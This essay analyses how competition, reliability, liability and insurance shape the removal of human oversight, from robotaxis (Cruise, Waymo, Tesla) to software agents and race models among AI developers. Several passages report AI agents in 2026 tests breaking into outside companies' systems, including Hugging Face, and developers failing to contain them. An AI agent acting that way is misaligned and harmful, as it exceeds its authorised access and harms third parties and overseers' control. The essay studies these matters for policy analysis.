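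Cruise came closest to fulfilling the forecasts before it failed. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. GM, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, ended its robotaxi work in December 2024.

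Crash data had shown warning signs. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared crashes per million miles in San Francisco. The rate was 15.5 for people driving for Uber, 15.7 for test cars with safety drivers and 14.1 for driverless Waymos. Driverless Cruise cars had a rate of 58.6 in the company's pilot and 63.9 in its commercial service. Human drivers leave many minor collisions out of their reports, so the comparison with Uber may be unfair to Cruise. But Waymo, like Cruise, had to report them, and its rate was less than a quarter of Cruise's.

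### Driverless vehicles in late 2026

Waymo leads the American robotaxi market, with public service in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In California alone, it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, or about 357,000 a week (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Its cars had no passenger for nearly half of their miles there, which reduces the savings on drivers' wages.

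People still help the cars from a distance. When a Waymo's software can't confidently interpret a scene, it sends a question to a remote worker, who answers but doesn't steer. Early in 2026 Waymo told Senator Ed Markey that about 70 of these workers were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. At $25 an hour, this help would cost less than 4 cents per paid mile in the earlier example. Cruise needed many more people, with about 1.5 operations staff per car who intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles, The New York Times reported in 2023.

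The low ratio works as long as the cars don't all need help at once. In December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco, and Waymo's cars sent so many requests for confirmation that a backlog built up and some cars blocked traffic while they waited.

Remote workers also make mistakes. Austin's school district had reported 19 cases of Waymos illegally passing stopped school buses by November 2025, and Waymo recalled its software the next month by sending the fleet an update. On 12 January 2026, another Waymo stopped for a school bus in Austin and sent a prompt to a remote worker in Michigan. The car was right to wait, but according to the NTSB, the worker answered "No" and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

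The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation that month after a Waymo robotaxi struck and injured a child near a school in Santa Monica. A researcher quoted in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* argued that the collision would have been much worse at the speeds many people drive in school zones. Fox News reports that in July 2025 the regulator closed an earlier investigation into Waymos that hit gates, chains and parked cars.

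Tesla is much further behind. It launched in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each with a human observer in the front seat, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025). On 3 September 2026 Tesla began commercial rides in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. The same day, the regulator opened an inquiry into how Tesla had certified about 1,000 Cybercabs as meeting federal safety standards, according to its notice (2026). US manufacturers certify their own cars and need an exemption only if a car doesn't meet the standards, according to Outlook Business' *No Steering Wheel, No Mirrors*. Amazon's Zoox obtained an exemption for its robotaxi in August, while Tesla hadn't applied for one.

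In China, Baidu said its Apollo Go service was giving more than 250,000 driverless rides a week by October 2025, a number similar to Waymo's. Around the same time, its competitor Pony.ai claimed that its newest robotaxis were covering their running costs in Guangzhou. Chinese drivers earn less than American ones, so removing them saves less per ride, which makes the spread of robotaxis there harder to explain by wages alone.

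Driverless trucks are at an earlier stage. Aurora, the start-up that took over Uber's self-driving unit, had planned to launch them in 2023 but did not begin runs between Dallas and Houston until spring 2025. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer, Paccar, though Aurora said the truck could drive safely without one. Paccar, with its name on the truck, had more to lose from an accident than to gain from saved wages.

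### How safe Waymo's cars are

The longest peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, covers 56.7 million driverless miles. Rates of injuries, airbag deployments and serious injuries were all significantly lower than for people driving similar vehicles on the same types of road in the same cities. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% less frequent (95% confidence interval 87 to 99%). None of the 11 types of crash was significantly more common.

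Waymo staff wrote that study, so an independent check matters. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, published one in July 2026. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police over about 50 million miles. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate is based on 64 crashes, so allowing for chance alone, the reduction could be between about 60% and 76%. Waymo's cars also had 81% fewer injury crashes, close to the 82% that Waymo reports on its own site.

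The institute still had to use mileage that Waymo supplied. Companies must report their crashes but not their miles, and no other operator publishes enough data to calculate a crash rate. So the evidence that driverless cars are safe covers only Waymo's cars, on city streets the company has mapped, and can't be applied to Tesla's.

The results also vary by city. The institute found a reduction of 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, where Waymo's site reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The 35% and 90% figures count different crashes, and Waymo adjusts its human benchmark for the streets its cars use most, so the San Francisco result depends heavily on the choice of comparison. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate, but the researchers had only about 555,000 miles to examine, according to Collision Repair Mag. At the average human rate, that distance would produce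 two or three crashes, so one more crash could change the result.

Insurance claims, which come from a different set of records, support the same conclusion. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re that covered 25.3 million miles and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. The reductions were almost as large compared with people driving new cars with modern safety features.

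By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver, about 100 million of them in the previous six months. It reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than its benchmark, which implies about three crashes instead of the predicted 58. Even allowing for chance with so few crashes, the reduction is probably at least 85%.

Waymo's mileage is close to the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation, but that figure assumes no deaths, and people have died in crashes involving Waymo's cars. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, killing a passenger in another car (Shaban, NBC Bay Area). *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) describes another fatal crash that August. Neither report attributes the crash to Waymo, but the human death rate also includes deaths in crashes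 that someone else caused. With two deaths instead of none, the distance needed rises to about 580 million miles.

### What carries over to software agents

Like cars, software agents can give a good demonstration long before they are reliable. Mahan's ride showed that a car could complete a trip, much as a 50% time horizon shows that a model can complete a task. Andrej Karpathy, who led the team behind Tesla's driving software until 2022, has argued that each extra nine of reliability, from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%, takes about as much work as the one before. If he is right, developers whose agent succeeds nine times in ten have done only a small part of the work needed to make it reliable enough for a high-stakes job.

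Some jobs require far more reliability than others, though. The shop with the cracked kettle breaks even without its clerk if the agent wrongly pays fewer than one refund in thirty. By the same formula, 89 refunds in a row without an error would show this with 95% confidence. A busy shop could collect that evidence in a day, if someone can tell which refunds were wrong. An agent that might delete a company's customer records needs a much lower error rate. To show that it deletes them less than once in a million actions, the company would need three million actions without a deletion.

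Many agent errors, unlike collisions, can also be undone, for example by restoring a file. Stopping is less disruptive too, since a stuck car blocks the road while a stuck agent handling a refund only delays the payment until a clerk looks at it. An agent can therefore ask for help far more often than a robotaxi without ruining the service.

Other differences make agents riskier. Waymo needed a vehicle, sensors and maps for every expansion, so it learned from Phoenix before its cars reached most cities. A developer can release a new agent, along with any faults, to all its customers on the same day. California could take Cruise off the road by suspending its permits, but no authority licenses an agent that pays refunds, so the main check is a lawsuit after something goes wrong. Researchers also know less about agents' accidents. Car companies must report crashes, while agent developers publish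 neither a full list of incidents nor the total hours of use over which they occurred.

### Did the pressure lose or win?

On one reading, self-driving cars show that strong competitive pressure can fail to produce autonomy for a decade. Few industries have had a stronger incentive to remove the human operator, and companies spent tens of billions of dollars trying, yet in 2021 almost every car on the road still had a driver. Uber and Cruise, which cut human supervision before their software was good enough, both left the business. A taxi driver who had retrained in 2016 because of the forecasts would have given up years of wages unnecessarily.

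On the other reading, competitive pressure eventually led to driverless cars. Investment continued after the self-driving programs at Uber, Argo and Cruise failed, because whoever removed the driver could still profit. Passengers in 14 American cities can now ride without a driver. Forecasters correctly predicted that cars would drive themselves, but they were wrong about when it would happen and which companies would succeed.

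Both readings are accurate, but they matter to different people. A worker or regulator planning for the next three years should discount the dates that executives announce, especially for work where rare errors have serious consequences. Someone asking whether a job will still need a person in 2045 should give the second reading more weight. Even so, Waymo ended up with one remote worker for every 43 cars, so competitive pressure greatly reduced supervision but did not eliminate it.

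Self-driving cars also offer a small test of the claim that competition leads companies to reduce supervision before their systems are reliable enough. Waymo's record counts against the claim, because its cars had fewer crashes than human drivers did. But Waymo belongs to Alphabet, whose advertising profits let it spend 11 years on the project before opening driverless rides to the public. Uber was losing money and trailing Waymo when it cut its test crews. We would expect this pattern if companies under less pressure supervise more, though two companies can't establish that. OpenAI and Anthropic look more like Uber, since they need revenue from today's agents to help pay for the next models. But they have an advantage that Uber's self-driving unit lacked, because customers already pay for their agents while a person still supervises them.

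## Will unreliability and liability slow the shift?

Businesses that pay for supervised agents can also choose to keep supervising them. If a shop owner can't trust an agent with refunds and can't insure herself against its mistakes, she is better off keeping her clerk. Rivals who dismiss their clerks too early will lose money, and they will lose customers to her. Firms that delegated too soon would then lose out to competitors, and agents would replace people only as fast as they became reliable.

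### Why a better model isn't enough

Arvind Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor gave the best-known version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which they call normal technologies even though both changed whole economies. Narayanan's slides on the essay divide the process into stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, and companies build products on it, such as a code editor with AI. Some people try the products early, for instance to make simple apps, but people and organisations adapt their habits only later. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic effects to take decades, because a hospital can't change its routines, training and rules as fast as a developer can release a model.

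The record of 2026 partly fits the view that unreliability and liability will slow the shift. Between August 2025 and November 2026, the best models' 50% time horizon grew more than tenfold. But the share of American firms that told the Census Bureau they used AI rose from about 18% in November 2025 to about 22% in July 2026. At that pace, the share wouldn't reach half until early 2031.

The Census figure gives a two-person plumbing firm the same weight as a bank and includes any use of AI, so it doesn't measure how many firms use agents. Adoption was higher among McKinsey's respondents. In 2025, 88% of them reported regular use of AI in at least one business function, though most of their organisations were still mainly running pilots, according to TechInformed's *Aon flags AI governance gaps as insurance scrutiny rises*.

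Rapid progress in the models doesn't refute the thesis. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor warned that people who came to agree with them because GPT-5 was disappointing may have misunderstood them. They also acknowledged that their view can sound almost tautological, which makes it hard to test. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply on LessWrong, attributes the essay's popularity mainly to people wishing it were true. That may be right, but it doesn't show whether the essay is correct.

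The thesis is weakest for firms that already use AI. When Anthropic made automated approval the default in Claude Code, its customers didn't have to buy anything, retrain anyone or reorganise a department. Firms that already have agents can drop supervision quickly even if most of the economy is slow to adopt them.

### How failures cancel the savings

Suppose a company pays 60,000 supplier invoices a year. Its clerks spend four minutes checking each one, which costs $120,000 at $30 an hour. An agent does the job for 25 cents an invoice, or $15,000, so the company expects to save $105,000 a year. But the agent sometimes pays an invoice that a clerk would have stopped, such as a duplicate or a fake. Suppose each of these errors costs the company $1,000 on average, after it has recovered what it can.

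| Wrong payments | Errors a year | Losses | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 600 | $600,000 | −$495,000 |
| 1 in 500 | 120 | $120,000 | −$15,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 60 | $60,000 | $45,000 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 12 | $12,000 | $93,000 |

An agent that gets 99.8% of invoices right, or one in 500 wrong, still costs more than the clerks, because the break-even rate is about one error in 570. A company that measured its errors would rightly wait to switch.

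The table also shows why competition may do little harm to firms that switch too early. A company that switches at one error in 500 loses $15,000 a year, which is probably too little to drive it out of business. It may not notice the loss, because it sees the smaller wage bill in the first month and may not find a duplicate payment until an audit. If the agent's error rate then halves, the company is $45,000 ahead of a rival that waited.

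Many early projects do fail. Gartner (2025), a technology advisory firm, forecast that companies would cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. Its analyst Anushree Verma said most of the projects were experiments "driven by hype". Cyprus Mail's *Over 40 per cent of agentic AI projects will be scrapped* (2025) reports Gartner's estimate that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell agents really did, while many others had relabelled their assistants and chatbots as agents.

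Gartner's forecast has a year left to run, so nobody can check it yet. Even if it comes true, it will be weak evidence that firms distrust agents. Only one of Gartner's three reasons concerns risk, and a firm that cancels a relabelled chatbot has learned little about agents. A company that cancels four of its ten projects also still has six agents. TechInformed also reports more direct evidence from McKinsey, which found in 2026 that nearly two thirds of respondents named security and risk as the main barrier.

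### Who pays when an agent errs?

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could claim the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But it also linked to a page explaining that Air Canada's policy ruled out claims after travel. The airline refused to pay, and Moffatt took it to a body that decides small claims in British Columbia.

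In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, said this amounted to claiming that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission." He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that customers didn't have to check one part of the site against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

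A small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave advice. But the reasoning seems to apply even more strongly to an agent that can pay refunds, because the firm has let it act as well as speak on its behalf. If an agent promises a customer something, the firm should expect to honour it. If the agent pays out too much, the firm bears the loss from the start.

The rule deters a firm only if customers bring claims. Suppose the chatbot had misled 100 people in the same way and only one had gone to the tribunal. Air Canada would have paid C$812 and kept about C$64,400 in refunds that the other 99 expected. Nothing suggests that the airline planned this, but it would have had little financial reason to check the chatbot's answers.

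### Europe's new rules for software

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive puts some of the cost on the company that made the software. Under the text from the Council of the EU (2024), software is a product however the customer gets it, including through the cloud, and an AI developer counts as a manufacturer. An injured person must still prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but not that the developer was careless. If the developer fails to hand over relevant evidence that it is required to disclose, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the developer shows otherwise.

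Under the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour stays liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Warnings don't make a defective product safe, and manufacturers must allow for foreseeable misuse, such as a machine operator's lapse in concentration. If courts extend that example to software, a developer couldn't escape liability just because a tired user clicked "approve" on her fiftieth prompt.

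But the directive leaves out most of the losses that agents cause in business. Only people, not companies, can claim. They can claim for death, injury, damage to property they don't use solely for work, and loss of data they don't use for work, but not for purely financial loss. A family whose personal agent permanently deletes its photos could therefore sue the developer, but the directive wouldn't cover Moffatt's fare or the shop's $60 for a kettle that was never cracked. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) concludes that software sold only to businesses is largely exempt.

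The EU's product liability rules cover products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). They can also cover an older agent, because a substantial update counts as a new product. Each member state must write the rules into its own law, and by August only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Germany published its act on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Austria still had no government bill in parliament five days before the deadline, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), a blog post by Januschewsky, a developer there. The UK's Law Commission is consulting on similar rules until January 2027.

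### Liability works on whoever pays

The break-even rule for human review given earlier includes the share of a loss that the firm bears, and liability law raises that share. It slows the shift to agents when the party that grants an agent autonomy also pays for its errors, but does little when the people harmed can't recover their losses.

| Error | Who granted the autonomy | Who loses at first | How the loser can recover |
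|---|---|---|---|
| A shop's agent refunds an undamaged kettle | The shop | The shop | Only through its contract with the vendor |
| An airline's chatbot promises a discount | The airline | The customer | By making a claim against the airline |
| A personal agent deletes family photos | The user, often by keeping the vendor's default | The user | In the EU, by suing the developer |
| A developer's agent breaks into another company during a test | The developer | The other company | Through a lawsuit or its own insurance |

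The shop has the strongest reason to be careful, even without a law. The developer in the last row has the weakest reason, although it could do the most damage. Agents entered company and government systems during the 2026 tests, but those companies and governments couldn't use the new directive, because it protects only individuals.

Liability also gives too little reason for care to a firm that can't pay for the harm it causes. If a start-up with $2 million in assets sells an agent that could cause $100 million of harm, it can lose at most $2 million, so it has reason to take only as much care as a loss of that size would justify. A large developer has more to lose and therefore more reason for caution, so a small rival can win customers from it by offering a less cautious product. Compulsory insurance would narrow this gap if insurers were willing to sell the policies, because they would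 charge for the whole risk.

### What insurers will cover

Insurance for the largest risks is hard to find. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, describes a Munich Re policy that pays up to $50 million for errors by AI models. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says the biggest AI companies would gladly buy billions of dollars of cover, but it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

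Ordinary firms usually rely on general insurance policies that neither explicitly cover nor explicitly exclude AI. The insurance broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risk insurers carry is "silent" in this way. Insurers have begun to limit this exposure. The organisation that writes the industry's standard forms published optional exclusions for generative AI in July 2025. Rosanes reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that there were 4,078 state-level filings of such exclusions by the end of July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force.

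The 2,369 insurers have not necessarily stopped covering AI, because the forms only let an insurer use an exclusion, and some insurers adopt all standard forms automatically. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* describes the rollout so far as limited, and Insurance Journal (2026) expected its extent to become clear only as firms renewed their policies. The standard forms may soon include another optional exclusion, for agents.

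Some insurance exclusions for claims "arising out of" AI output are worded so broadly that they could include an injury with only an incidental link to AI. For example, a business might not be covered when a customer slips on a wet floor if AI software had scheduled the cleaning. Some of the new policies that do cover AI also have large gaps. Bloomberg Law describes some that exclude any system whose workings the policyholder can't explain, which could rule out most language models.

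In the invoice example, the agent now makes one error in 5,000 and saves the company $93,000 a year, but each year there is a 1% chance that a fraudster will trick it into paying out $5 million. The expected loss is $50,000 a year, so the company still gains $43,000 on average. But if a $5 million loss would bankrupt the company, a positive average may not justify the risk. The company could pay an insurer, say, $70,000 a year to take on that risk and still save $23,000.

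If no insurer will sell the policy, the company has good reason to keep a person checking its largest invoices, but not all 60,000. A clerk can approve the largest 1%, or 600 invoices, in about 40 hours a year, for $1,200. At two or three invoices a working day, she is unlikely to tire like the testers who approved dangerous commands. The company would also need a daily spending limit, since a fraudster could split one large payment into many small ones.

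### Could liability speed up delegation?

Insurance can also make firms more willing to use agents. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, firms in a healthy insurance market adopt safety measures to get lower premiums, the measures become cheap and standard, and more firms then feel able to use the technology. On this view, exclusions slow the shift to agents and good policies speed it up.

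Demand for such policies appears strong. The Geneva Association, an insurance industry research body, found that more than 90% of the businesses it surveyed thought they needed cover for AI risks, and over two thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums to get it. But Erin Kenneally, whose company supplies insurers with evidence about AI risk, told Hinton (2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*) that most companies haven't bought AI-specific policies.

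Insurers are starting to write policies specifically for agents. From 1 January 2027, Cowbell will sell cover to small and medium-sized American firms for agents that exceed their authority or act without a required approval, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. The policy can cover misdirected payments, the risk that worries the invoice company. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that the start-up Harbor wants to monitor all of a client's agents, block their bad decisions and cover the remaining risk with its own money. Harbor has just raised $10 million, a fifth of what Munich Re will pay out on a single policy, so it can't back many large losses on its own.

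An insured firm has less reason to be careful, because its insurer pays for most of its errors, so insurers usually set conditions. If the insurer requires software that monitors the agent, as in Harbor's plan, a firm could meet that condition and still remove its human approvers. Vendors that charge only for successful work reduce the buyer's risk too, but usually by no more than the fee.

Negligence law, which requires reasonable care, could also come to favour software. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed that a party is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the expected harm the precaution would prevent. The break-even rule for human review makes the same comparison. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check caught far more dangerous commands than people did. A company that relied on people alone and let a command destroy a customer's records might struggle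 to convince a court that it had been careful.

Courts can require a precaution before an industry adopts it. In 1932 Hand's court held a tugboat company responsible for cargo lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, although few tugs carried them. A judge would want better evidence about automated checks than one vendor's test on people with nothing at stake. The tugboat case also required owners to add a radio and did not allow them to dismiss the captain. But people in Anthropic's test caught very few of the commands that the software missed, so a company could argue that a human approver added too little to count as reasonable care, except where the law requires a person.

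### After the incidents of 2026

Insurers and brokers responded publicly to the year's incidents, in which agents broke into outside companies' systems. In October the head of insurance broking at Marsh, the world's largest broker, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step". He said Marsh would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposed exclusions, but conceded that agents create new kinds of risk.

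The law firm Stewarts examined how insurance might apply to the attack on Hugging Face in *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026). A company attacked by agents can probably claim on its cyber insurance, because typical policies cover unauthorised access by a person or a program. The company that runs the agents has less certain cover. Its cyber policy may not cover damage to others, and its cover for professional mistakes generally requires a wrongful act by the company, which may be hard to establish if no person made an identifiable error.

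Customers seem to have changed less. Meta says millions of people have set up Muse since the attack, and Anthropic made automated approval the default in Claude Code only a month after it. This evidence is indirect, since a company that tightens its agents' permissions has no reason to announce it. Developers could settle the question by publishing how many business customers restricted their agents after July.

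Customers also had little reason to react, because the agents in these incidents belonged to the developers, which were testing or training them, and the damage fell on outsiders. An office manager who read about the Hugging Face incident learned that OpenAI had failed to contain its own agents, but her invoices had still gone to the right suppliers.

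## Can rivals or governments keep competition from eroding oversight?

The incidents of 2026 gave most customers little reason to demand more caution, so restraint had to come from developers or governments. A developer considering restraint has to guess what its rivals will do.

### Two kinds of race

Suppose two developers each earn $10 billion a year while their staff closely oversee their agents. If one cuts oversight alone, it releases products sooner and earns $13 billion. The other's earnings fall to $5 billion, because it loses customers to its rival and the rival's accidents put people off AI. If both cut oversight, neither gets ahead, and accidents reduce each one's earnings to $7 billion.

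| | B keeps oversight | B cuts oversight |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps oversight | A $10bn, B $10bn | A $5bn, B $13bn |
| A cuts oversight | A $13bn, B $5bn | A $7bn, B $7bn |

Whatever B does, A earns more by cutting oversight. The same is true for B, so both cut it, and each earns $3 billion less than if neither had. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose that when only one developer cuts oversight, careful customers and staff leave it and regulators investigate, which costs it $5 billion. If both developers cut oversight, neither stands out, so the other figures stay the same.

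| | B keeps oversight | B cuts oversight |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps oversight | A $10bn, B $10bn | A $5bn, B $8bn |
| A cuts oversight | A $8bn, B $5bn | A $7bn, B $7bn |

A now prefers to keep its oversight if B does, but still prefers to cut it if B cuts. This is an assurance game, in which A's best choice depends on how much it trusts B. With these figures, A should keep its oversight if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do the same.

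The more rivals a company has, the harder it is to trust that all of them will be careful. If it has five rivals and each is independently 90% likely to be careful, the chance that all five are careful is 59%. If each is 85% likely, the chance falls to 44%, and the company does better to cut its own oversight if one careless rival is enough to take its customers.

In the assurance game, B wants to keep its promise as long as A does, so an inspector who can show each that the other is careful solves the problem without fines. In the prisoner's dilemma, A gains by breaking its promise even if the inspector proves that B is honest. Only a penalty of more than $3 billion would deter A, and the inspector is needed to catch the breach before anyone can impose it.

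Rivals can also punish a competitor that cuts oversight by cutting their own. Suppose A and B play the prisoner's dilemma every year, and each thinks there is a 50% chance each year that the race ends. If A cuts oversight first, it earns an extra $3 billion in the first year. If B notices and cuts its own oversight from the second year on, A's expected later losses are also $3 billion. If B takes longer to notice, A comes out ahead, so verification has to be quick as well as accurate.

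### What makes cooperation likely

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, listed five factors that make cooperation between developers more likely. One is trust. The other four, which correspond to figures in the tables, are that developers gain a lot when everyone is careful (the $10 billion), lose little if a rival cheats (the fall to $5 billion), gain little by cheating (the rise to $13 billion) and lose a lot if everyone cheats (the fall to $7 billion).

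They also asked why drug companies, which gain a great deal by being first, don't race to the bottom on safety. They answered that liability law, regulators and buyers penalize those companies for their failures. AI developers face weaker penalties, because customers can't judge how safe a model is, much of the harm falls on other people, and regulators know less than the companies do.

They assume that being first is valuable, but admit that it may not be. A company that comes second can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. If that advantage is large enough, the $13 billion shrinks towards $10 billion and companies have little reason to race.

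### How much safety a race costs

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety teams give up when they compete to build the first powerful AI. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the AI, which causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and each other team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

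Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more than losing, so the team gains ε*se*/μ. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. It stops cutting when the gain and the loss are equal:

$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n} \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

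If this exceeds 1, the team takes every precaution. Armstrong and his co-authors also solved the cases in which each team knows its own capability and in which everyone knows everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Importance of skill (μ) | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
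| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Disaster is less likely when teams feel less enmity toward each other and when skill matters more, and it is usually more likely when more teams compete. Surprisingly, knowing teams' capabilities increases the danger. If everyone's capability is public, the leader reduces its safety until the second team has no reason to cut its own further. The leader's safety then equals its lead divided by the level of enmity, *e*. When *e* is 1, a leader that is only 0.2 ahead has an 80% risk of disaster.

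The model has one race and one winner, whereas agents from several developers caused incidents in 2026. Its teams also can't make promises or inspect one another's precautions, so the result about information is not an argument against safety inspections. But the result suggests a downside to publishing how fast a developer is progressing, as METR did when it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

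### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, set out the safeguards the company needed at each level of capability. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had committed to pause development if it lacked those safeguards. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that commitment when Anthropic has no significant lead over its competitors. Firstpost reports that the company attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

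PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's reasoning that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that pauses alone corresponds to the careful developer in the tables, which falls to $5 billion while its rival carries on. The new condition also resembles the race model, in which a leader can take more safety precautions the further ahead it is.

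A conditional promise makes sense in an assurance game, where caution is worthwhile only if others are cautious too. But a promise that depends on the size of a lead does little to reassure rivals, because it lapses when the race is close, which is when mutual restraint is most valuable.

The change also damaged trust in Anthropic, and rivals that remember it will put less weight on the company's next promise. The post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by someone who had pushed for the change, pointed out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. It conceded that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that the policy was binding. A LessWrong commenter replied that employees had described it as binding more than a dozen times.

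### What developers promised after the summer

After the summer's incidents, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and it released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. These pauses show that a developer can stop for a while without losing its competitive position. They are weaker evidence that a developer will give up an advantage for safety, since a company that has just lost control of its own agents has other reasons to stop.

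Employees of AI companies called for a slower pace in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. In September, Anthropic's chief executive linked to it in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same access as its employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, the governments of those countries would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally.

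Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to admit evaluators too, while Elon Musk replied "Dario is right", according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Their agreement in principle is weak evidence of an assurance game, since every developer in either table wants its rivals to be careful. Altman's promise is better evidence, because admitting evaluators takes time and reduces a company's secrecy, and OpenAI matched Anthropic quickly.

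Amodei warned that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support. Antitrust law is one likely obstacle, because rivals that agree to delay their products can look like a cartel.

In October, six METR employees received office space, company hardware and access to internal systems at Anthropic. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remained off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can remove narrowly defined details, and METR can object publicly. Anthropic and OpenAI previously sought much more control over what evaluators published. Both companies still choose their evaluators.

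Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praised the commitment but thought the companies had not fully kept it because they still protect their intellectual property. Anthropic's heavy cuts to METR's first assessment support his view.

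### Six weeks and fourteen days

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei called for laws requiring risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. He still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic had already delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research that would make later models more capable.

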